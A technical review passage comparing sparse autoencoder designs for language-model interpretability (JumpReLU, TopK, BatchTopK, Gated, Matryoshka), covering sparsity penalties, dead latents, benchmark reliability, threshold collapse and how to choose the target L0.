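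Both formulas apply to the number of latents active on each input, not to the average. Suppose the target is 100, and half the inputs activate 50 latents while the other half activate 150. The average equals the target, but the Gemma Scope 2 penalty is 50λ. The penalty discourages the SAE from using more latents on complicated inputs and fewer on simple ones, a flexibility that is one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would avoid this.

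*SynthSAEBench* keeps the linear penalty and adjusts its coefficient during training. Its autotuner multiplies λ by a number m, which rises when L0 is too high and falls when it is too low. At each step it:

1. updates a running average of L0, giving the newest batch a weight of 1%;
2. computes the relative error, |L0 − L0*|/L0*, from that average;
3. changes m by a fraction 0.0003 × tanh(10 × relative error);
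4. makes that change 100 times smaller if L0 is already moving towards the target.

For a target of 25 and a running average of 30, the relative error is 0.2, so m rises by about 0.029% per step. If L0 is already falling, m rises by only 0.00029% per step, which keeps L0 from overshooting. The autotuner can multiply λ by ten in about 7,700 steps, a small part of a 195,000-step run. It keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

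Unlike a quadratic penalty, this approach penalizes every active latent equally on every input, so the SAE can use more latents where they help. The autotuner can also hit the target L0 exactly, because it keeps raising m until the excess is gone. A quadratic penalty exerts no pressure at the target, so L0 settles slightly above it if some pressure is needed to keep it there. With the Gemma Scope 2 formula applied to the average, a required pressure of 0.4λ would leave L0 10% too high.

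None of these methods determines what the target L0 should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix features that tend to occur together, because mixing them improves reconstruction. In their toy model with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88).

They also found that BatchTopK SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 did not fully recover. This supports introducing the sparsity penalty gradually, as all the language-model recipes here do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise λ over 10,000 steps, McDougall and colleagues over 50,000, and Conerly and colleagues over the entire run.

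### Why latents die

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. SAEs on other models can have many more. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found almost no dead latents in SAEs on GPT-2 but 72% in SAEs on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, using the same SAE settings for both models.

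They trace much of the difference to the average activation, μ. A latent with encoder direction w has a pre-activation, before any biases, of

w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same on every input, and only the second depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets a constant contribution of about −10, which the other dimensions can almost never outweigh, so it is dead before training begins. A latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on almost every input.

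Simon and colleagues measure the severity with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder directions and roughly normal activations, the share of latents that start below zero on all of 100,000 inputs is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, with an upper limit of 50%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the observed share of such latents well, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

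The formula assumes a cut at zero, but the same argument works for a JumpReLU. If the threshold is k standard deviations of the varying part, the share becomes Φ((k − 4.26)/γ). For γ = 15, a threshold of one standard deviation raises the share only from 39% to 41%, so the offset accounts for most of this share at the start.

Training can correct the offset, because the encoder subtracts b_dec and b_dec can learn the mean, but this is slow. In an experiment on artificial data with TopK SAEs and γ = 20, b_dec had learned only about 90% of the mean after two million steps. Starting b_dec at the centre of the data is much quicker. Simon and colleagues, who ran the experiment, recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, because a few tokens with huge activations can pull the ordinary mean away from the rest. On one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B,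 starting from the ordinary mean increased dead latents from 58% to 92%, while starting from the geometric median left none.

Most of the experiments use TopK, but centring also helped JumpReLU SAEs. Dead latents fell from 62.8% to zero on the vision model DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Centring also brought dead latents to zero on AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, but L0 rose above 640, when the target was about 64. These two results do not count as successes, because latents are easy to keep alive if they can fire that often.

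Anthropic's recipe instead addresses this problem by setting each encoder bias from data, which cancels that latent's constant offset, whatever its direction. Simon and colleagues note that this implicitly accounts for the mean. The original recipe has no such step, but it is mostly unnecessary on language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

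Latents can also die later in training. In a ReLU SAE that started with no dead latents, Simon and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them. They did not analyse JumpReLU SAEs, but the training rule suggests how the same thing could happen there. The sparsity penalty can push a threshold above all of a latent's pre-activations. Once the threshold is more than ε/2 above the largest of them, neither it nor the latent's encoder direction gets a gradient. A larger ε widens the window, so the threshold can learn from inputs further below it, and the pre-activation loss provides a gradient at any distance.

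### The recipes side by side

Values in brackets are on the original scale, with a mean squared activation length of one. For Anthropic's recipe they assume 4,096 dimensions.

| Recipe | Sparsity penalty | Parameters it trains | ε | Initial θ | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | λ · L0 | thresholds | 0.001 | 0.001 | no special treatment |
| Conerly and colleagues | tanh | thresholds, encoder, decoder | 2 (0.03) | 1.1 (0.02) | encoder biases set from data; pre-activation loss |
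| McDougall and colleagues | quadratic around a target L0 | thresholds | 0.001 | 0.001 | no special treatment listed |
| *SynthSAEBench* | λ · L0, with λ autotuned | thresholds | 1 (0.035) | 1 (0.035) | no special treatment listed |

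## How the designs compare

Training a JumpReLU SAE balances the number of active latents (L0) against reconstruction error, so it sets L0 only indirectly. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues scaled up for language models in 2024, fix this number directly. Most comparisons since then have compared TopK or its successor, BatchTopK, with the Gated and JumpReLU designs.

### Choosing latents by rank

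A TopK encoder computes pre-activations, keeps the k largest on each input and sets the rest to zero. There is no sparsity penalty to shrink the activations it keeps. A latent that never ranks among the top k would get no gradient, so training usually includes an auxiliary loss. The strongest dead latents (typically 512) are used to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error, and the squared error of this second reconstruction is added to the training loss with a weight of about 1/32.

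The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across n tokens. L0 still averages k, but a single token can use more or fewer latents.

Suppose a batch has two tokens and k is 2. Suppose also that the decoder directions are at right angles, so leaving out a feature adds the square of its strength to the error.

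| Token | Feature strengths | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

Both methods use four activations. TopK leaves a total squared error of 9.35, nearly all of it from the feature of strength 3 that did not fit into the first token's quota. BatchTopK leaves only 0.51 because it can give some tokens more activations than others. In a real BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that begins each text carries little information and activated very few.

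*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference through Lagrange multipliers, the weights an optimiser gives to constraints relative to its objective. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, TopK's cutoff falls between 3 and 4 for the first token and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the second, while BatchTopK's falls between 0.5 and 2 for both.

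An L0 penalty also adds the same amount, λ, to the loss for every active latent on every input. A JumpReLU SAE controls the average number of active latents indirectly through a fixed λ, while BatchTopK sets that average directly, and the effective penalty per latent follows from it. The two designs are therefore closely related, although BatchTopK ranks latents by the size of their pre-activations and not by how much each one reduces the error.

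### One threshold or many

During BatchTopK training, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This would be awkward afterwards, because the same sentence could activate different latents in different company. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold once training is over. They run the SAE on a number of batches, note the smallest activation that survives in each, and take the average:

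θ = E_X [ min { z_ij(X) : z_ij(X) > 0 } ]

Here X is a batch and z_ij(X) is the activation of latent j on input i after the selection. In the example above, the smallest activation kept is 2. From then on, a pre-activation above θ passes unchanged and any other becomes zero. This is a JumpReLU, except that all the latents share one threshold. L0 is no longer held at k, so it can drift on text that differs from the training data. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this conversion.

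In principle, a separate threshold for each latent should do better than a shared one. With an L0 penalty of λ = 0.04, the threshold of an isolated latent settles at 0.2, as an earlier section showed. If a latent's feature is present on only 60% of its borderline inputs, the same reasoning gives a threshold of √(0.04/0.2), or about 0.45. A shared threshold must be too high for the first latent or too low for the second.

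Rescaling each latent by the right factor can turn any JumpReLU SAE with positive thresholds into an equivalent one whose latents all share one threshold. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 0.5, multiplying its encoder weights and bias by 4 multiplies its pre-activation by 4, so it activates on the same inputs with a threshold of 2. Dividing its decoder column by 4 then keeps its contribution to the reconstruction the same. Separate thresholds therefore add to what an SAE can compute only if its decoder columns must all have the same length.

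JumpReLU's learned thresholds may help training. BatchTopK's ranking has no gradient, so training gets no direct signal about whether a latent's scale should be larger or smaller relative to the shared cut-off. JumpReLU estimates this signal from inputs near each latent's threshold. In experiments so far, the benefit seems to be very small.

### The comparisons of 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs when they introduced the JumpReLU design in July 2024. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, and all had converged by then. For a fair comparison, the team trained Gated SAEs with both the original loss and the simplified one, gave TopK its auxiliary loss, and checked that a faster, approximate version of the TopK selection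 did not worsen results.

At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. They also took less compute to train than TopK SAEs, because JumpReLU acts on each latent separately, while TopK has to partly sort all of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the design "a mild improvement". Their published results come from one language model, though they mention similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

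They also ran a blind study like the earlier one on Gated SAEs. For each design, layer and site, they picked the three SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, 81 in total. Five raters each judged whether one latent from every SAE mostly responded to a single concept. The 405 ratings were distributed similarly for all three designs.

With 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the share of "yes" answers. It also could not have detected problems with the latents that fire very often, because these make up less than 0.06% of an SAE and the raters probably never saw one.

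A much larger automated study used Google's Gemini Flash model to write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then to predict from the explanation how strongly the latent would fire on each token. On average, the predictions correlated slightly better with the real activations for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but this difference was far smaller than the variation among latents of the same design. The true activations were hidden during prediction, but the passages were the same ones the model had used to write the explanations, which probably raised the scores of every design. Even a JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

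These results agree with a comparison that Cunningham and Conerly published at Anthropic in June 2024. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, that comparison found that TopK and Gated latents were about equally interpretable, but that TopK SAEs had more latents that fire very frequently.

In December, Bussmann and colleagues published a comparison of BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU. They trained SAEs for a billion tokens on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with L0 near 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. It also had lower squared error than JumpReLU on both models at every L0. It damaged the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU did at every L0 on GPT-2, but only at an L0 of 16 on Gemma. These results fit the abstract's description of BatchTopK and JumpReLU as "comparable" better than the introduction's claim that BatchTopK consistently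 outperforms JumpReLU.

### Reconstruction against use: SAEBench

All these rankings rest mainly on reconstruction. To test whether they predict anything else, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. The designs were ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka BatchTopK. P-annealing keeps the ReLU but moves its penalty from L1 towards L0 during training. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested groups at once, such as the first 128 and the first 512. Each group must reconstruct the input without using the latents after it, which encourages the early latents to represent broad concepts.

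The eight metrics cover four kinds of quality:

- Reconstruction, measured by loss recovered.
- Interpretability, measured by how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it.
- Concept detection. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can classify text by, say, language or profession. A second test looks for feature absorption, in which a general latent has arbitrary gaps because more specific latents have taken over part of its job. A latent for words beginning with S might, for instance, stay silent on 5% of them.
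- Disentanglement, or whether one can change one thing without disturbing others. RAVEL edits latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes latents for gender, for example, from a classifier that has confused gender with profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks that deleting the latents for one class harms only that class. The unlearning test suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and checks that other knowledge survives.

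Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate, and the targets for L0 ran from 20 to 640. Karvonen and colleagues focus on SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For L0 below 100, their ranking by reconstruction has TopK ahead of JumpReLU, the reverse of the slight edge that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found:

| Comparison | Language model | Training tokens | Order by reconstruction |
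|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | JumpReLU level with TopK or slightly ahead; Gated behind JumpReLU |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 1 billion | BatchTopK ahead of both JumpReLU and TopK on squared error |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.5 billion | BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, ReLU |

JumpReLU does best where training lasted longest, plausibly because its training starts slowly, though the comparisons also differ in other ways. If Karvonen and colleagues used the original starting threshold and bandwidth, the threshold would take about 107,000 of the run's 244,000 steps to climb from 0.001 to 0.1, by the previous section's rough estimate. Using identical settings for every design makes the comparison simpler, but those settings do not suit all of them. The differences mostly disappear for L0 between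 100 and 500, where only ReLU and p-annealing still do worse.

The designs rank differently on the other metrics. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs, fifth on reconstruction, came first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. P-annealing beat Gated SAEs on absorption although it reconstructed worse. ReLU SAEs, last on reconstruction, did about as well as the others at unlearning and had the best single-latent probing scores when L0 was above 200. But probing scores fell in a narrow range, and the unlearning test used the only question set of its kind that Gemma 2 2B could answer well enough.

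Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered for every design, but it worsened absorption for all of them (only slightly for Matryoshka) and SCR for most. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same trends in the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, at widths of up to a million latents.

Matryoshka's advantage has little to do with how an SAE selects which latents fire. The best-performing version uses the BatchTopK activation function, and its loss would also work with JumpReLU. Among designs that differ mainly in their activation function, Karvonen and colleagues found clear gains over ReLU on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but there is no comparable gap between JumpReLU and TopK or BatchTopK.

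### How reliable are the scores?

Some of these scores have since lost much of their standing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the metrics. The first check was to score one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any spread was noise, and from it one can calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference means anything:

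| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, deleting 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. When Chanin deleted 500 latents at a time, both scores got worse as the SAE trained. On artificial data, where a perfect SAE is possible, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR with 10 deletions. TPP with 10 deletions had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had learned the true directions. Chanin advises against using either metric. Two of Matryoshka's five wins are therefore weak evidence that it is the better design. The audit did not cover absorption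 or unlearning.

The most reliable metric was the larger probing test, which uses 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025). It distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs well, but even this test had trouble distinguishing variants of one design. When Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, a different version scored best for each seed on several of the metrics. Small differences between JumpReLU and BatchTopK on a single run of SAEBench are probably not worth interpreting.

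### When the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. Its standard test uses 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Many features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, and some features tend to occur together. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, as is presumably also true of SAEs trained on real language models.

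This comparison covers five designs, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds at each L0. It is fairer to JumpReLU than SAEBench is, because it uses the autotuned λ and the wider window described in the previous section. It scores each design on the average cosine similarity between its decoder directions and the true directions they match best, and on F1. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings where its feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires.

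JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 of 20 and 25, and their directions and reconstructions were very close. Learning a separate threshold for each latent therefore gave no noticeable benefit over using a single shared threshold, even with λ tuned automatically. The test did not include Gated or plain TopK SAEs.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the best design. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best directions and the best F1, about 0.88. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, much as gradient pursuit does, reconstructed best but scored badly on both directions and F1. When the experimenters packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps to lower the error.

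*SynthSAEBench* found that when feature strengths varied widely, standard L1 SAEs learned the most accurate directions of any design, though reconstruction and F1 fell for every design. It does not explain why. At least on these data, accurate strengths and accurate directions evidently do not always go together.

Even the best SAE scored well below logistic regression trained on the activations with labels for each feature, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison is uneven because the SAEs were trained without labels, but it shows that the activations contain the information needed to detect the features.

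### Losing to a linear probe

The same gap appears in language models. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including several developers of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, reported that their SAEs had performed worse than a simple baseline on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers, called probes, on Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20, using 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

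A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

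Part of the problem was information that the SAE lost. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones. Better reconstruction might recover some of this, but fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data, which closed about half the gap for sparse probes, only reduced the reconstruction probe's deficit from 0.048 to 0.039. This suggests that much of the benefit came from latents that matched the task better, not from more complete reconstruction.

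Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same on a far wider range of tasks. They used JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 113 datasets, they used validation data to choose the best probe from a set of standard methods, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the set improved test results. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce or classes unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when labels were noisy. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse.

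Sam Marks objected to DeepMind's conclusion. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. A fairer test would let a person read the latents and rule out the irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues had themselves suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail.

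In the exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of mind. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, known faults such as absorption had piled up, and the few successes seemed narrow. SAEs were also still useful for discovery. While preparing the experiment, Smith and colleagues had noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed this before training any probes, which helped the linear probe they were competing against. (As they acknowledge, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without an SAE.)

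Marks's objection is a good one for perfect SAEs, but it is a weaker defense of small architectural gains. Nobody compared Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on the harmful-intent task, so the result does not favor one over another. It does show that an SAE can be near the best available on reconstruction and still lack latents for a concept that a linear probe easily detects. Moving from TopK to JumpReLU changes reconstruction slightly, but there is no evidence that it changes which concepts get a latent.

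Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and advised those who continued it to focus much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the faults that make SAEs fail in practice. They cited the Matryoshka SAE as an example of promising work because it reduced absorption, though it made reconstruction somewhat worse.

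## When learned thresholds drift or collapse

Nearly all the comparisons so far involve SAEs that trained successfully, but training a threshold can fail badly. The clearest case comes from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduces a Gated SAE variant with two thresholds per latent.

### Collapse after the thresholds start to learn

An ordinary latent can only add its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so a property with two opposite ends, such as pressure that is too high or too low, needs two latents. A sign-aware latent can also subtract its direction. It computes a gate pre-activation π and compares it with two learned thresholds, δ⁺ and δ⁻. Its output is positive if π is above δ⁺, negative if π is below −δ⁻, and zero in between. With both thresholds at 0.5, the output is positive when π is 0.8, negative when π is −0.7, and zero when π is 0.3. As in a Gated SAE, a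 separate calculation sets the magnitude.

At six sites in two language models, sign-aware SAEs explained about as much variance (within 2.5 percentage points) as Gated SAEs with twice as many latents. However, a latent's positive and negative activations rarely have opposite meanings. Two language-model judges found a clear opposition in only 2 of the 135 latents on which they agreed.

The thresholds can be trained without a straight-through estimator because the sparsity penalty and the auxiliary loss depend on how far π passes a threshold, and so change smoothly as the threshold moves. Both have zero gradient while π lies between the thresholds, so gradient descent cannot move the thresholds of a latent that is silent on every input. In the experiment on SmolLM3-3B, an open language model, the thresholds were held fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps and then trained. Dead latents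 were reinitialised every 12,500 steps.

At five of the six sites this worked. At the sixth, the residual stream halfway through SmolLM3-3B, full-width SAEs with 32,768 latents often ended up reconstructing worse than a constant guess (an FVU above 1). The table shows FVU for three random seeds at four strengths of the sparsity penalty:

| Approximate L0 | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
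| 274 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 72 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| 49 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| 27 | 1.44 | 5.26 | 0.55 |

Loss recovered can stay high despite this kind of failure. One collapsed SAE with an L0 of 109 had an FVU of 1.08, yet replacing the activation with its reconstruction raised the language model's loss only from 3.15 to 4.03. Zeroing the activation raises the loss to 11.76, so the SAE still recovered 90% of it.

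To find the trigger, the experimenters checked the training histories of every run they had kept from this site and trained twelve more full-width SAEs. In the original full-width runs that went wrong, the error typically rose sharply about eight steps after threshold training began. All twelve new runs collapsed, whether the thresholds were held fixed for 80,000 steps, for 40,000 or not at all, and reducing the weight of the auxiliary loss did not help. In the runs with thresholds fixed for 80,000 steps, the collapse began within four steps of when the thresholds were released. This timing is strong evidence that training the thresholds triggers the collapse.

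One setting separated the runs that collapsed from those that didn't. When reviving a dead latent, the training code could either keep the latent's old thresholds or reset them. Adding up all the runs at this site gives:

| Width | Thresholds of revived latents | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | kept | 64 | 0 | 20 |
| Full | reset | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Half | kept | 16 | 4 | 4 |
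| Half | reset | 0 | 0 | 56 |

A run is called "collapsed" if its final FVU was above 0.5 or its error stayed above ten times its earlier level for over a tenth of the later steps. "Degraded" is a milder version. Of the 56 stable half-width runs with resets, 48 ran for the full 450,000 steps.

The experimenters conclude that the instability comes from dead latents. Judging by the loss, this may happen because a dead latent's thresholds stay where they were when it died, while revival gives it new weights. Unless the thresholds are also reset, they may not suit the new weights, so the latent may stay silent or fire on the wrong inputs.

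The evidence that resets help is much stronger than this explanation of why they help, which does not fit the timing very well. All thresholds keep their initial values until step 80,000, so resetting them before then would change nothing. The next revival comes at step 87,500, but the collapse begins almost immediately after step 80,000. Perhaps the reset does something more, or the stable runs differ in some other way.

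The remedy is also better established at half width than at full width, where the runs with resets stopped after 200,000 or 225,000 steps and a quarter of them had already degraded. The experimenters did not test every combination of width, initial threshold and reset. They recommend using both resets and small initial thresholds, but in another setting, the MLP output of Pythia-1B, starting at 0.001 instead of 0.1 raised the share of dead latents from 0.8% to 27%.

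These results don't show that learned thresholds are unstable in general. The plain Gated SAE also learns its thresholds, through its gate biases, and all 24 of its runs at the troublesome site were stable. The experiments did not include JumpReLU SAEs. When reviving dead latents in a JumpReLU SAE, it is reasonable to reset their thresholds too, since this takes little effort, but whether it prevents any instability is unknown.

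### Noise and the drift of L0

A threshold can also train without collapsing and still miss the intended sparsity. Baker and Li (2025) encountered this in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies SAEs that add random noise to the pre-activations before deciding which latents fire. They hoped the noise would push latents towards more general features. Their SAEs had 2,048 latents and trained for 10,000 steps on GELU-1L, with a target L0 of 256. For JumpReLU, they used a quadratic penalty on the distance from the target.

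| Initial noise (standard deviation) | JumpReLU L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 269.5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 270.3 | 78% |
| 0.14 | 268.1 | 71% |
| 0.22 | 331.4 | 63% |
| 0.37 | 202.7 | 47% |
| 0.61 | 121.7 | 34% |

Up to a noise level of 0.14, L0 stayed about 5% above the target, much as it did without noise. At higher noise levels, it first overshot the target by 30%, then fell well below it at the two noisiest settings. TopK cannot drift like this because it fixes L0.

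Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the sparsity penalty can lower the thresholds. The thresholds are likely to lag because noise spreads the pre-activations out, which can leave fewer of them in the narrow window where they affect a threshold's updates. The runs were also short. At the learning rate of the original JumpReLU recipe, a threshold could change by at most a factor of two in 10,000 steps, though Baker and Li's settings may have allowed faster changes.

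The race does not explain the overshoot. Noise can also push an inactive latent above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.1, noise deactivates a latent at 0.3 16% of the time and activates a latent at 0.1 equally often. At an L0 of 256, inactive latents outnumber active ones by seven to one, so noise could easily activate more latents than it deactivates. Which effect is larger depends on how many pre-activations lie close to the threshold on each side.

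TopK still reconstructed its inputs less well as noise increased, even though its L0 was fixed. At the noisiest setting, it explained only 25% of the variance, less than JumpReLU did with fewer than half as many active latents. JumpReLU also explained more variance at the other noise levels.

These results come from one layer of a very small model, and ordinary SAEs add no such noise. They are mainly a warning that a learned threshold may not keep L0 the same when the distribution of pre-activations changes quickly.

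### When the target itself is wrong

An SAE can also reach its target L0 exactly and still learn the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs whose L0 is too low mix features that tend to occur together. Their smallest example shows why this mixing lowers the training loss.

Suppose two features are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when active. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. An average of 1.2 features are active per input, but the SAE is allowed only one latent per input. Each latent's encoder and decoder share a direction, so the squared error is the squared length of the part of the input perpendicular to the active latent's direction.

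Suppose first that each latent matches one feature. When both features are present, the SAE must leave one out, which costs an error of 1. Now turn the first latent towards the second feature, so that it points along 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.4 times the second:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error, separate latents | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
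| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent reconstructs the first feature less well when that feature is alone, but the improvement when both features are present outweighs this loss. The average error falls by more than 60%, even though the latent no longer corresponds to either feature.

The calculation keeps the second latent aligned with the second feature. If that latent's direction can change too, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error to zero. The first latent matches the first feature and fires when that feature appears alone, while the second points halfway between the two features and fires when they appear together. This SAE has no latent for the second feature, and its latent for the first feature is inactive whenever the second is also present.

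In a larger example with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the SAE's L0 to 1.8. They started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all picked up some of it. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of it, and when the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

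Their formal proof does not quite match this pattern. It covers an SAE with no biases, where mixing a little of an omitted feature into a latent always reduces the error at first, whatever the correlation. The decoder offset probably explains the mismatch. It can supply the omitted feature's average contribution, which leaves another latent to correct only for how much more or less often than average that feature appears when the latent fires. This difference is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones and zero for uncorrelated ones.

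This is a problem because the case for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs rests largely on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. Below the true L0, an SAE with the correct features can do worse on that frontier than one with mixed features, so a better frontier there may partly reflect mixing that improves fidelity. In these examples, too high an L0 also mixes some latents but leaves many correct, whereas too low an L0 affects all of them.

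### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows how many features are really active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. Train SAEs at a range of L0 values and, for each, compute

c_dec = the average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of decoder directions

When many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap. For example, if two otherwise unrelated unit-length latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. The best L0 should therefore be the one with the least overlap. In the toy model with a true L0 of 11, overlap was lowest at an L0 of 11.

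In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs did best on a large set of sparse probing tasks at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up had an L0 below 100, which is too low by this test.

The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the right one. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, and its minimum lies somewhere in that range. The argument also assumes that the true features are nearly orthogonal. If a language model gives related concepts similar directions, even the correct decoder will have some overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside probing where labelled data exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize overlap, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot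 of tuning on language models.

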